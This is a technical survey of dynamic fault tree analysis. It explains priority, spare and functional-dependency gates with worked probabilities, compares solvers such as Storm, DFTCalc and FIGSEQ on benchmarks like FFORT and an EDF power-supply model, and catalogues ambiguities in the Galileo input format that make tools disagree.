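# Disagreements among dynamic fault tree tools on shared benchmark models

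## Dynamic fault trees and the programs that solve them

A fault tree is a diagram that shows how component failures combine to cause a system failure. Bell Labs devised the method in 1961, and millions of engineers now use it daily, according to Katoen and Stoelinga (2017) in *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods*. Dynamic fault trees, which Joanne Dugan and her colleagues introduced in 1992 for fault-tolerant computers, extend the method to systems in which the order of failures also matters. Solving a dynamic tree by hand is impractical beyond a few components, so engineers describe the tree in a text file and use a program to calculate the probability that the system fails. Several programs read the same files, but on some files their answers differ, in one published case by a factor of more than twenty.

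### Components, gates and the top event

The leaves of the tree are *basic events*, each the failure of one component. Above them are *gates*, which fail when their inputs fail in a certain pattern. An AND gate fails when all its inputs have failed, an OR gate when at least one has, and a voting gate when at least k of its n inputs have. The survey *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) uses the example of a computer that has three memory units but needs only two, which calls for a 2-of-3 gate. If each unit fails with probability 0.1, the gate fails with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The gate at the root is the *top event*, the system failure that the analyst cares about.

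One component may feed several gates, as a power supply does when two processors depend on it, so most "trees" are strictly speaking graphs. A program has to keep track of shared components. If both inputs to an AND gate are the same event, with probability 0.1, the gate also fails with probability 0.1, but multiplying as if the inputs were independent would give 0.01.

Most models give each component a constant failure rate λ, so it fails within time t with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, and its age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. The analyst then picks a *mission time*, such as the ten hours of a flight. The *unreliability* of the system is the probability that the top event happens within the mission time, and the *reliability* is one minus that. The other common measure is the *mean time to failure*, the average time until the top event, which for a single component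 is 1/λ.

### Gates that depend on order

The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, describes a system with a primary unit, a standby unit and a switch between them. If the switch breaks after the primary has failed, the system keeps running because the standby has already taken over. If the switch breaks first, the system goes down as soon as the primary fails. An AND gate over the switch and the primary fails in both cases. The *priority-AND gate* (PAND) fails only if its inputs fail from left to right, here the switch and then the primary. If they fail in the wrong order, the gate can never fail and is called *fail-safe*. The University of Twente's *BDMP Input Format*, a guide to a related kind of tree, lists an inclusive version of the gate, which also fails when both inputs fail at the same instant, and an exclusive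 version, which does not.

A *functional dependency* (FDEP) has a trigger and a list of dependent components, which fail at the moment the trigger does. The handbook's example is a network element that links three processing nodes. When the element fails, nobody can reach the nodes, so the tree counts all three as failed. The failure of a node does not affect the network. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that if the model has no repairs, an analyst can replace the dependency with an OR gate over each node and the trigger.

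The *spare gate* is the most intricate of the common gates. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2018) explain it in *One Net Fits All* with a motorbike that carries one spare wheel. The front and rear wheels each have a spare gate, and both gates list the same spare. When the front wheel fails, its gate *claims* the spare, which is then no longer available to the rear. If another wheel then fails, no spare is left, and the gate above that wheel fails. Claiming the spare also *activates* it. Until then it is dormant, and it fails at its ordinary rate multiplied by a *dormancy factor* between 0 and 1. A cold spare has a factor of 0 and cannot fail while dormant, a hot spare has a factor of 1 and fails at the same rate whether dormant or active, and a warm spare has a factor in between.

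A *sequence enforcer* (SEQ) prevents components from failing in certain orders. For example, it can model a pipe that has to crack before it can burst. It is easy to confuse with a PAND gate, which lets its components fail in any order but itself fails only if they fail in one particular order.

### From a tree to a number

Take two components, A with failure rate 0.1 and B with failure rate 0.5, and a mission time of 1 in whatever unit the rates use. In the text format that most of the programs accept, a PAND gate over the two needs four lines:

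```
toplevel "Z";
"Z" pand "A" "B";
"A" lambda=0.1 dorm=0.0;
"B" lambda=0.5 dorm=0.0;
```

Here `lambda` is the failure rate and `dorm` the dormancy factor, which has no effect because neither component is a spare. From such a file a program typically builds a continuous-time Markov chain, a random process that moves between states at fixed rates. Each state records which components have failed and, where it matters, in what order. For A and B there are five states:

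```
              0.1                 0.5
          +--------> A failed ----------> A, then B
both work |
          +--------> B failed ----------> B, then A
              0.5                 0.1
```

The unreliability of a gate is the probability that at time 1 the chain is in a state where the gate has failed. The AND gate has failed in both final states. Since the components fail independently, its unreliability is $(1 - e^{-0.1})(1 - e^{-0.5})$ = 0.09516 × 0.39347 = 0.0374.

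For PAND(A,B) only the upper final state counts. Write a and b for the two rates. B has to fail at some moment s within the mission, and A has to have failed by then:

$$\int_0^t b e^{-bs}\,(1 - e^{-as})\,ds = (1 - e^{-bt}) - \frac{b}{a+b}\left(1 - e^{-(a+b)t}\right)$$

The first term on the right is the probability that B fails within the mission time, and the second subtracts the cases in which B fails first. Substituting the numbers gives 0.39347 − 0.83333 × 0.45119 = 0.0175.

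| Gate over A and B | States that count as failed | Unreliability at time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OR | all except "both work" | 0.4512 |
| AND | both final states | 0.0374 |
| PAND(A,B) | "A, then B" | 0.0175 |
| PAND(B,A) | "B, then A" | 0.0200 |
| AND, with a SEQ that puts A first | "A, then B", in a chain without the arrow to "B failed" | 0.0206 |

The last row is higher than PAND(A,B) because the sequence enforcer removes the histories in which B fails first and spoils the order.

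The handbook has a shorter formula for the order of two failures, a/(a+b), which gives 0.167 for A before B. This is the probability for a mission without end, and the longer formula tends to it as t grows. Multiplying 0.167 by the AND figure gives too low an estimate for a short mission. The product is 0.0062, little more than a third of the right answer, because the two orders are almost equally likely when both components fail within a short time.

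PAND gates have other odd properties. PAND(A,B) has no finite mean time to failure, because B fails first five times out of six and the gate then never fails. A less reliable component can also make the system safer. Raising B's failure rate from 0.5 to 20 lowers the unreliability from 0.0175 to 0.0050, because B then nearly always fails before A. Ruijters and Stoelinga consider this kind of behaviour to be often a sign of a modelling error.

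The same method works for the motorbike. The Storm project's guide gives the two mounted wheels a failure rate of 0.5 each, and the spare a rate of 1.0 in use and a dormancy factor of 0.1. The mounted wheels therefore start with a combined failure rate of 1.0, and the spare fails in storage at rate 0.1. Once the spare is on the bike, the next wheel failure causes the bike to fail and occurs at rate 1.5; if the spare failed first, that rate is 1.0. At time 1 the bike is intact with probability 0.33287, running on its spare with probability 0.27435, and running without a usable spare with probability 0.03501. That leaves a failure probability of 0.3578. Storm prints 0.3577681657, from a chain of ten states, and a mean time to failure of 1.606. The guide calls the first figure the bike's *reliability*, although it is the probability of failure, so anyone comparing published numbers should check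 which of the two is reported.

### The programs

Galileo was the first program for dynamic fault trees, and the text format shown above is named after it. It splits a tree into modules that share no components. It converts modules without order-dependent gates into binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no functions from which the probability can be calculated directly, and converts only the other modules into Markov chains. Keeping the chains small matters because they grow exponentially with the number of components. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that three modules of 1,000 states each are easy to solve separately, whereas a single chain for all three would need a billion states.

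DFTCalc, from the University of Twente, builds its process from small pieces. In *DFTCalc*, Arnold, Belinfante and colleagues give every leaf and gate its own interactive Markov chain, a Markov chain that can also exchange signals such as "A has failed" with other chains. The program joins two pieces, hides the signals that no other piece uses, replaces the result with a smaller equivalent, and repeats this until one piece is left. A developer can change the meaning of a gate by changing only its piece. Whole subtrees can serve as spares or triggers. DFTCalc can also handle non-determinism, where the model leaves a choice open without giving it a probability. The answer is then a range. For one pump system that Galileo could not express, Katoen and Stoelinga report an unreliability between 0.00586 and 0.00598 from CORAL, DFTCalc's predecessor.

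Storm is a probabilistic model checker, a program that takes a random process and computes the probability of a precisely stated property, such as the system failing within 500 hours. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a general tool, open source since 2017, that accepts fault trees among several kinds of input. Storm translates a tree into a Markov automaton, which is a Markov chain with room for non-deterministic choices. If the tree leaves no choice open, the result is an ordinary Markov chain. Like Galileo, Storm treats the tree as a whole and can also split it into modules. The example computer system from the NASA handbook has 1,426 states as a whole, but after splitting, the largest chain has five. Researchers still use the Galileo format with Storm. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a toolchain that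 turns combined attack and fault trees into Galileo files for Storm, and warns that dynamic fault trees come in dialects with subtly different meanings.

Simulators do not build the complete chain. They draw random failure times, work out what happens to the system, and count the runs in which the top event occurs before the mission ends. Plain simulation is useless for very reliable systems, since an unreliability of 10⁻³⁰ would take about 10³⁰ runs to produce a single failure. DFTRES, which Budde, Ruijters and Stoelinga present in *The Dynamic Fault Tree Rare Event Simulator*, avoids this problem with importance sampling. It makes failures more frequent in the simulation and scales down the weight of each run to compensate.

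### Different accuracy or different processes

Suppose two programs both interpret the four-line file above as the five-state chain. The exact answer for both is then 0.0175. A plain simulator that makes 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.0013, so it might well print 0.016 or 0.019. *Numerical error* is the difference between a program's output and the exact answer for its interpretation of the file, and here includes the sampling error of simulators. More runs reduce a simulator's error, and a stricter tolerance usually reduces the error in programs that solve the chain by calculation.

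Programs can also disagree because they solve different processes, each correctly. The process a file stands for depends on the *semantics*, the rules that define what a tree means, and not all programs follow the same rules. Katoen (2023), in *Verification Conquers Fault Tree Analysis*, gives an example with the same two components and mission time. The top event is a PAND gate whose left input is an OR gate over A and B and whose right input is B. DFTCalc returns 0.0175, the probability that A fails before B within the mission. Storm returns 0.3935, which is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, the probability that B fails at all. The programs differ in how they treat a failure of B that reaches both inputs of the top gate at the same instant. In the same talk, Katoen compares the speed of Storm, DFTCalc and DFTRES on FFORT, a public benchmark collection, with an error bound of 10⁻⁴. The gap between 0.0175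 and 0.3935 is more than three thousand times that bound, and greater numerical precision would not close it.

Junges and colleagues find that the published semantics can be told apart using only the order in which failures pass up through the gates, when a functional dependency takes effect, and how they treat choices that the model leaves open.

However, a difference in semantics may change the result only slightly. A program that read the inputs of the PAND gate from right to left would return 0.0200 instead of 0.0175, a difference of less than two standard errors for the simulator with 10,000 runs. An analyst who made only one comparison could easily attribute it to chance.

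## Benchmark collections and the results reported on them

Engineers can test a fault tree program by running it on trees with known answers, and the University of Virginia group behind Galileo tried to supply a set of these. In *A benchmark for quantitative fault tree reliability analysis*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2001) pointed out that the available programs ranged from fast approximations to full Markov analysis, which left engineers with the difficult job of validating any program they were considering. They proposed a published collection of reasonably hard examples from real systems, each with its correct solution, and used their own examples to help validate Galileo.

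They acknowledged that the weak point of the plan is obtaining the correct solution. For two components, an integral like the one for PAND(A,B) gives it. A tree with a few dozen components can lead to a chain with thousands of states, and then the reference value has to come from another program, which may contain the same mistake. Simulation is a more independent check, but it is usually accurate to only two or three digits. Where people disagree about the semantics, there is no correct answer until someone chooses the rules.

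Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022) note in *BDDs Strike Back* that Galileo and its predecessor DIFTree had been unavailable for more than a decade. Galileo's published results survive as printed numbers, but nobody can rerun Galileo with a different mission time, or remove gates one by one to find which one causes a difference from a newer program.

### FFORT and the recurring examples

The main public collection today is FFORT, short for "Fault tree FOResT", at the University of Twente. *FFORT* (2019), the paper that introduced it, reports 202 trees. Each comes as a Galileo file with a reference to its origin, a description in words or as a diagram, the failure rates, and results for standard measures such as reliability, availability and mean time to failure. Visitors can search for trees by feature and submit new trees or results. FFORT has since added attack trees, which describe how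 an attacker might reach a goal, and Boolean-driven Markov processes (BDMPs), a related type of model from the French electricity company EDF. The whole collection is in a public Git repository.

The website describes the stored values as results from earlier analyses. Each value is the output of some program for some version of the file, and it becomes a reference value once an independently written program has confirmed it. Before comparing a new result with a stored value, a user should find out which program produced the stored value and for what mission time.

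Many of the trees in circulation are variations on a handful of systems. Junges, Guck and colleagues (2015), in *Fault Trees on a Diet*, describe seven families with 183 trees in all:

| Family | Origin | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| HECS | example computer system from the NASA handbook | 44 |
| MCS | multiprocessor with spare memory, first published as a Petri net | 44 |
| Railway crossing | industrial model of sensors, barriers and a controller | 36 |
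| Sensor filter | synthetic, generated automatically from an architecture model | 39 |
| Movares | railway systems from a Dutch engineering company | 8 |
| Cardiac assist system | hypothetical medical device from the research literature | 8 |
| Alkylate plant | section of a chemical plant | 4 |

The first four families account for 163 of the trees because they are easy to enlarge, for example by adding barriers to the level crossing or requiring k out of m identical computers to work. RWTH Aachen University offers most of the files for download in original and simplified form.

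Junges, Guck and colleagues tested how much simplifying the tree first with another program helps DFTCalc. It solved 174 of the 183 trees with simplification and 125 without. They compared run time, memory and the number of states. They relied on a proof that each rewriting rule preserves reliability and mean time to failure to support the claim that the probabilities stay the same.

Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving and Model Checking*, took a similar approach with Storm. Their five trees were HECS, the cardiac assist system, the multiprocessor, a variant of a heat rejection system and the "cascaded PAND", in which priority gates feed other priority gates. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that each simplified tree was equivalent to the original, and then solved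 both with Storm. Simplification reduced the number of states by a factor of up to six and the time needed by a factor of up to 133,000. Both studies guard against errors in the simplification, but each uses a single solver. If that solver handles a gate incorrectly, it will do so both before and after simplification.

### DFTCalc and Coral

Arnold and colleagues published probabilities from DFTCalc and its predecessor, Coral, side by side. They ran both programs on the cardiac assist system, two versions of the multiprocessor, and two versions of the fault-tolerant parallel processor (FTPP), a computer with four groups of processors.

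| Tree | Printed mission time | Failure probability, both programs | States, Coral | States, DFTCalc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiprocessor, 2 modules | 10,000 | 0.998963 | 18 | 18 |
| Multiprocessor, 4 modules | 10,000 | 0.997927 | 151 | 151 |
| Cardiac assist system | 10,000 | 0.0460314 | 16 | 16 |
| FTPP, groups of 4 | 1 | 0.0192186 | 142 | 72 |
| FTPP, groups of 5 | 1 | 0.0030616 | 2,167 | 400 |

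DFTCalc and Coral agree on all five trees to the last printed digit, even where DFTCalc reduced the chain to a fifth of the size. This is good evidence that DFTCalc reproduces Coral's results, but weaker evidence that either is right, because both build the chain from the same kind of small pieces and follow the same published semantics. Arnold and colleagues do not include Galileo in the comparison and give no probability from it. They conclude that DFTCalc is faster than Galileo because it is faster than Coral, which an earlier paper had found to be faster than Galileo.

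The unreliability printed for the cardiac assist system, 0.046, is inconsistent with the printed mission time of 10,000 hours. The system is small enough to check by hand. It fails if its processors, its motors or its pumps fail. A crossbar switch and a system supervisor each have a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the failure of either disables both processors. The probability that at least one of the two fails within 10,000 hours is $1 - e^{-0.4}$ = 0.33, so the system's unreliability cannot be as low as 0.046.

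For 1,000 hours the calculation goes as follows. The parts fail independently, so their probabilities of survival multiply.

| Part | Probability of surviving 1,000 hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbar switch and supervisor | $e^{-0.04}$ | 0.960789 |
| Processor with a warm spare | $3e^{-0.05} - 2e^{-0.075}$ | 0.998201 |
| Motor with a cold spare and a switch | $1.1e^{-0.1} - 0.000045$ | 0.995276 |
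| Two pumps with a shared cold spare | $1.2e^{-0.2} + 4e^{-0.1}(1 - 1.1e^{-0.1})$ | 0.999411 |

The small correction for the motors covers the case in which the switch fails before the primary motor does and the spare would otherwise have kept the device going. The product is 0.953969, so the unreliability is 0.0460314, which matches the printed value in every digit. For 10,000 hours, the same formulas give about 0.66.

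The spare pump has a dormancy factor of 0.1 in the paper's list of failure rates but 0 in the input file shown in the screenshot of DFTCalc's web page. The published value for 1,000 hours fits the input file. A factor of 0.1 would raise the result to 0.0460580.

The multiprocessor has a larger discrepancy. With the printed failure rates and a mission of 10,000 hours, the two-module version has an unreliability of about 0.058, almost all of it from the power supply. A mission of 100,000 hours gives the published 0.998963, but only if the backup disks have a failure rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the printed 8 × 10⁻⁸. The published value for the four-module version is consistent with the same corrections.

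DFTCalc and Coral evidently solved the same files correctly, so none of this casts doubt on them. But a reader who entered the cardiac assist system from the printed table, ran it in Storm with a mission time of 10,000 hours and got 0.66 would seem to have found a fourteenfold disagreement between programs, even though the programs had solved different problems. Anyone using a published probability as a test should therefore start from the original input file and work out at least one part of the tree by hand.

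### Comparisons of speed

Most of the larger comparisons measure speed. Katoen compared Storm, DFTCalc and DFTRES on 369 FFORT benchmarks, for both unreliability and mean time to failure. Storm solved more of them in one second than either of the others did in an hour. He presents a plot of run times but no count of the benchmarks on which the three programs agreed. This omission is unfortunate because DFTCalc and Storm are known to disagree on the small PAND tree from the same talk. The runs must have produced hundreds of pairs of probabilities, and a list of the pairs that differed would have shown directly how often the semantics matter in practice.

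Users of these programs worried about speed for a long time. One tree in Katoen's talk was designed in 2005 so that its Markov chain would be practically impossible to solve without approximation. Storm now builds the full chain of 66,001 states and solves it in about a second, or in 0.015 seconds after reducing it to 514 states.

DFTRES is harder to test against exact values, because its main use is on trees that the exact programs cannot handle. Budde and colleagues ran it on four FFORT trees with repairs: versions of HECS and FTPP, a set of cabinets, and a model named RBC. They estimated the unreliability for seven mission times between 0.001 and 1, each time requesting a 95% confidence interval with a relative error of 5%. The run time hardly depended on how small the probability was, which is the purpose of importance sampling. Budde and colleagues report no exact values for comparison,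 and Storm could not have supplied them because it did not support repairs. Versions of these trees without repairs would have allowed a check. For more on the program's performance, they refer to two 2019 evaluations of earlier versions.

Basgöze and colleagues ran Storm and two established programs for static trees, SCRAM and XFTA, on 215 static trees: 161 random trees, 40 from the older Aralia benchmark set, 11 models of railway stations and sprinkler systems, and 3 models of a ship lock. They used each program to compute the minimal combinations of failures that make the system fail, the unreliability at one time and at 10,000 times, and a measure of each component's importance. They explicitly state that they "asserted that the obtained results are the same for all three tools". Some runs hit the limit of five minutes or 30 GB, so the agreement covers the cases that finished. They also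 left out three Aralia trees with negation, which Storm does not support.

The agreement is some evidence that Storm's arithmetic and its handling of shared components are correct. It is not evidence about PAND gates or spares, because static trees have none. Basgöze and colleagues also tested 124 dynamic trees, but they compared only the run times of three Storm configurations and used no other program. Forty of the 124 were Aralia trees in which they had replaced a single component with the same small FTPP tree. This is a sensible way to test speed, but the forty trees test the meaning of dynamic gates no more than one tree would, because they all have the same dynamic part.

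Newer literature has moved towards using Storm alone as the standard solver. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) runs it on 125 random trees with an average of 239 nodes and reports run times, mostly under three seconds. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* also names Storm as its example of a solver. SAFEST, a commercial program with a graphical editor, grew out of Storm's fault tree code, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is correct. Comparisons of dynamic-tree probabilities between independently developed programs are hard to find from 2024 or later.

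### The EDF power supply

The most informative published comparison concerns the emergency power supply of a French nuclear plant. Bouissou (2017) described the system in *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems* and invited others to solve it. Two bus bars carry power to the plant's control systems and cooling pumps, and the top event is the loss of both. Power normally comes from the grid or the plant's own generator. If the grid fails, the plant tries to run at reduced power to supply only itself, an unstable mode known as house load. The switch to house load fails one time in five, and house load itself then fails at a rate of 0.1 per hour. The next backups are two diesel generators, followed by a combustion turbine. The failure rates are invented for confidentiality but have realistic orders of magnitude.

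Bouissou published a formal model, the data and a few of the likely failure sequences, but withheld the overall probability until others had tried to calculate it. Withholding the answer, which Zhu and colleagues had not proposed, prevents people from adjusting a model until it gives the expected number.

The formal model is a BDMP, a fault tree with *triggers*, which put parts of the system into use when other parts fail. It has 81 basic events and, by a rough estimate, 2⁸¹ states. Bouissou, Khan and colleagues (2020) solved it with four programs in *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs*. The team included people from EDF, the Aachen group that develops Storm, and the company behind RiskSpectrum. The comparison was therefore no longer blind, but for each program the team had a member who knew it well.

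FIGSEQ, from EDF, lists the sequences of events that lead to failure, adds up their probabilities, and puts an upper bound on what it has left out. YAMS, also from EDF, is a plain simulator. RiskSpectrum is a commercial program licensed for more than 60% of the world's nuclear plants, and works with combinations of failures, largely without regard to their order. Storm does not read BDMPs, so the team translated the model into a dynamic fault tree, using a set of nine rules that some of them had published earlier. Since Storm could not handle repairs, they also removed the repairs from the model for this part of the comparison. The unreliabilities were:

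| Mission time | FIGSEQ (upper bound) | YAMS | Storm | RiskSpectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 h | 3.448 × 10⁻⁶ (3.453 × 10⁻⁶) | (3.23 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁶ | 3.495 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.812 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 h | 7.986 × 10⁻³ (7.993 × 10⁻³) | (8.05 ± 0.2) × 10⁻³ | 7.925 × 10⁻³ | 2.740 × 10⁻² |
| 10,000 h | 0.359 (0.361) | 0.359 ± 0.003 | 0.3604 | 0.4071 |

Bouissou and colleagues' table shows Storm's result within FIGSEQ's interval only at 10,000 hours. At 100 hours it is 1.2% above FIGSEQ's upper bound, and at 1,000 hours it is 0.8% below FIGSEQ's estimate. Bouissou and colleagues nevertheless write that Storm's results always lie in FIGSEQ's interval, and take this as a sign that the translation worked. All three Storm results do fall within the simulator's wider intervals.

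A difference of 1% in a probability based on invented failure rates matters for checking whether two programs solved the same process, though not for a safety case. The table lists Storm's results as accurate to machine precision, and FIGSEQ's bound is supposed to cover everything FIGSEQ discarded, so numerical error should not explain the difference. The translation may have changed the process slightly, one of the accuracy claims may be too strong, or the table may contain a misprint. The paper does not explain the difference, because its text treats the values as consistent.

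RiskSpectrum's results are much higher than FIGSEQ's at short mission times because it ignores the order in which components fail. Its result is 8 times FIGSEQ's at 100 hours, 3.4 times at 1,000 hours, and 1.1 times at 10,000 hours. In the typical failure scenario, the plant loses the grid, then house load, then the two diesel generators in either order, and finally the turbine. The model allows only two of the 120 possible orders of these five failures, while RiskSpectrum counts all 120, which would suggest a ratio of 60. The ratio at 100 hours is only 8, probably in part because house load is almost certain to fail by then, so its place in the order makes little difference. At long mission times, order matters even less because most components have failed.

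With repairs included and a mission of 10,000 hours, FIGSEQ gave 3.84 × 10⁻⁵ and YAMS (3.80 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁵, while RiskSpectrum gave 1.34 × 10⁻⁴ with a newer method that takes some account of order. The team then shortened the repair time for a loss of the grid by a factor of ten, and the results fell to 3.85 × 10⁻⁶ for FIGSEQ and 1.46 × 10⁻⁵ for RiskSpectrum. According to the text, the ratio between the two programs dropped from 3.9 to 3.3, but the printed values give 3.5 before the change and 3.8 after it, so the ratio rose. As with the cardiac assist system, it is worth redoing the arithmetic in a published comparison before drawing conclusions from it.

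### Trees on which every program should agree

If Storm and DFTCalc gave the same probability for every standard example, that agreement would mean more if the examples often allowed the known differences in semantics to affect the result. Those differences matter when several things fail at the same instant, as when one failure reaches both inputs of a PAND gate or two spare gates need the same spare at once. It is therefore useful to count how often this can happen in the basic versions of the best-known trees.

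| Tree | PAND gates | Functional dependencies | Shared spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac assist system | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiprocessor, 2 modules | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FTPP, groups of 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Railway crossing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| HECS, simplest version | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The benchmark trees contain two PAND gates, seven dependencies and seven shared spares, but none of these combine in a way that would expose a difference between tools. In the cardiac assist system, the inputs of the PAND gate are a switch and a motor with no common cause of failure. The dependency there disables two processors at once, but both belong to the same spare gate, which fails regardless of which processor fails first. In FTPP, each network element disables one processor from each of the four groups, and each group has its own spare, so no two gates compete for a spare. In the railway crossing, a broken cable disables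 four sensors at once, but they feed a voting gate, which ignores the order of failure. The multiprocessor's power supply also affects only gates that ignore order. In the simplest HECS tree, which FFORT prints in full, two processors share a spare, but nothing makes them fail together, and their independent exponential failure times coincide with probability zero.

A program with DFTCalc's rules and a program with Storm's rules should therefore return the same value for all five trees. On Katoen's example, which has only two gates and two components, their results differ by a factor of 22. Enlarging the standard trees mostly adds more of the same parts, so 163 variations on four systems provide much less evidence about semantics than 163 different systems would.

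The RiskSpectrum method that overestimated the result of the EDF benchmark by a factor of about 3.5 was within 3% of FIGSEQ on a very similar model, the power supply of a data centre. According to Bouissou and colleagues, the main difference between the two models is that the data centre starts its diesel generators as soon as the grid fails and has no equivalent of house load. An engineer who had tested RiskSpectrum only on the data centre would have concluded that the order of failures hardly mattered.

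Some larger trees contain more of the relevant gates. The translated EDF model has 5 PAND gates, 8 spare gates, 40 dependencies and 2 sequence enforcers among its 200 elements. It would make a good test for two fault tree programs, but the published comparison is between Storm and programs that read the original BDMP. Anyone can count the candidate trees in the whole FFORT repository with a short script. For every PAND gate, the script can list the components under each input and the triggers that affect them, then look for overlaps. For every shared spare, it can look for a trigger that reaches two of the gates that use the spare. Some of the trees it finds will be harmless, but the rest are worth running in several programs.

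Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness when the programs share code. DFTRES simulates automata that DFTCalc translates from Galileo files, so if DFTCalc misinterprets a gate, both programs will return the same wrong probability. In the *Docker image for the DFTCalc tool with the Storm backend*, a ready-made software package, Storm does the final calculation for DFTCalc. Comparing that version of DFTCalc with Storm tests their translations of the tree but not the solver, which they share.

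## How programs read the same input file differently

Most dynamic fault tree programs accept Galileo's text format, but no single document defines what every line means. *Galileo User's Manual & Design Overview* (Sullivan and Dugan, 1998) defined the original version. FFORT's *Fault Trees Input Format* adds repairs, inspections and gradual wear, and changes some of the older rules. Storm's parser documentation cites both as definitions of the format, although they differ on some points and leave others unspecified.

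A pump with one reserve pump needs four lines:

```
toplevel "Pumps";
"Pumps" csp "Main" "Reserve";
"Main" lambda=0.1;
"Reserve" lambda=0.1;
```

The first line names the top event. Each other line describes either a gate, with its type and its inputs from left to right, or a basic event, with its attributes. The types `csp`, `wsp` and `hsp` are cold, warm and hot spare gates. The file gives no dormancy factor for the reserve pump and no unit for the failure rates. An analyst who typed "reserve" in one line would also need to know whether the program is case-sensitive.

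### The missing dormancy factor

In the original format, the type of gate decides how a waiting spare behaves. Sullivan and Dugan multiply the spare's failure rate by zero under a cold gate, leave it unchanged under a hot gate, and multiply it by the `dorm` attribute only under a warm gate. FFORT defines the three gates in the same way. In Storm, the dormancy factor belongs to the component instead, and the keywords `wsp`, `hsp`, `csp` and `spare` all behave the same, according to Storm's *DFT Input formats*. Arnold and colleagues also attach the factor to the basic event in DFTCalc, and describe only one kind of spare gate. The same applies to DFTRES, which reads Galileo files through DFTCalc. In PTC's commercial software, the factor also determines whether a spare is cold, warm or hot, according to the help page *Spare Gate*.

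The reserve pump in the file above is therefore cold in Galileo. In Storm, `csp` does not make the pump cold, and the answer depends on the value Storm fills in for the missing factor. The Storm and FFORT format pages give no default, and neither does the University of Twente's *DFTCalc Web-Tool* page.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. With failure rate λ and dormancy factor α, the first of the two pumps fails at rate λ(1 + α), and the survivor then fails at rate λ, whichever pump it is. The unreliability at time t is

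$$1 - \frac{(1+\alpha)\,e^{-\lambda t} - e^{-(1+\alpha)\lambda t}}{\alpha}$$

which tends to $1 - (1 + \lambda t)e^{-\lambda t}$ as α goes to zero. For λ = 0.1 and a mission time of 1, it is 0.0047 with a cold spare, 0.0069 with a factor of 0.5, and 0.0091 with a hot spare. The gap widens quickly with the number of spares. With three reserve pumps instead of one, the unreliability is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ if they are cold and 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ if they are hot, a ratio of 21.

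The gate keyword and the dormancy factor can also contradict each other. They agree in DFTCalc's file for the cardiac assist system, where the pumps have `csp` gates and their shared spare has a factor of 0. If an analyst changed the factor to 0.1, Galileo's rule would still produce 0.0460314 at 1,000 hours, while Storm's would produce 0.0460580, a difference so small that it could be mistaken for rounding.

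FFORT warns that a file is also ambiguous when one component is a spare for gates of different types. Suppose one of the two pump gates in the cardiac assist system were hot and the other cold. Galileo's definitions would then give the waiting spare both its full failure rate and a rate of zero. The probability of the pumps failing within 1,000 hours would be 0.00059 if the program treated the spare as cold and 0.00086 if it treated the spare as hot. This problem does not arise in Storm, because the spare has one factor whatever gates use it.

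Analysts can avoid most of this by choosing the matching keyword and writing `dorm` for every component, including those inside a spare subsystem, which are dormant until a gate claims the subsystem. They also need to check how each paper uses its terms, because Arnold and colleagues call a component with a factor of 1 "warm", while most other authors call it "hot".

### Names, roots and double distributions

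The example on FFORT's format page, the simplest HECS tree, has a capitalization error. The gate for the operator interface lists "Hw" and "SW" as its inputs, but the line with the hardware's failure rate is for "HW". A program that ignores case reads the tree as intended, but for one that distinguishes case, "Hw" is undefined and the safe response is to stop. If the program treated "Hw" as a component that never fails, the calculated unreliability at time 1,000 would drop from 0.1064 to 0.0606. Neither FFORT's format page nor Storm's has a rule about case.

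The original Galileo format requires a tree to have a single root, so an unattached "HW" would be an error, and checking for this might have caught the slip. FFORT's version allows several roots, partly so that one file can hold several top events and partly so that functional dependencies need no parent. In the original format, a dependency has a dummy output that the user has to connect somewhere. DFTCalc's file for the cardiac assist system connects it to the OR gate at the top.

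Programs can treat such a dummy differently. Arnold and colleagues ignore it in calculations, whereas FFORT defines a dependency as a gate that never fails. The two rules give the same result under an OR gate but not under an AND gate, because an input that never fails prevents the AND gate from failing.

Leaving the dependency unattached carries the opposite risk, because a program that collected only the parts below the top event would omit it. In the cardiac assist system, the crossbar switch and the supervisor would then have no effect on the processors, and the unreliability at 1,000 hours would be 0.0071 instead of 0.0460.

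A basic event with two distributions causes larger errors. Consider this line:

```
"A" prob=0.3 lambda=0.1;
```

In FFORT, a line that gives an event both `prob=0.3` and `lambda=0.1` describes a component that has a 0.3 probability of being able to fail and, if it can, fails at rate 0.1. The probability of failure by time 1 is then 0.3 × 0.0952 = 0.0285. Galileo requires exactly one type of distribution per event, so the line is invalid under Sullivan and Dugan's rules. Storm lists `prob` and `lambda` as separate kinds of event and does not describe combining them. A program would return 0.3 if it used only `prob` and 0.0952 if it used only `lambda`.

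### Time units

Galileo's time units are generic, and Sullivan and Dugan leave it to the user not to mix seconds with days. The later versions of the format have no units either. A program therefore cannot detect that someone has entered rates per hour and a mission time in years.

Storm's guide and FFORT's format page both print a file for the HECS example, with the same structure but different numbers. Every failure rate in Storm's file is ten times the rate in FFORT's, and its spare processor has a dormancy factor of 0 instead of 0.4. For a mission time of 500, Storm prints 0.5117 for its own file, while the exact answer for FFORT's file, with the spelling of "HW" corrected, is 0.054.

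Changing the mission time for FFORT's file to 5,000 cancels the factor of ten and gives 0.5151. The remaining difference comes from the dormancy factor. Anyone who compared the two results by benchmark name alone would have found a tenfold disagreement and might have blamed the solver.

### Two readings of the sequence enforcer

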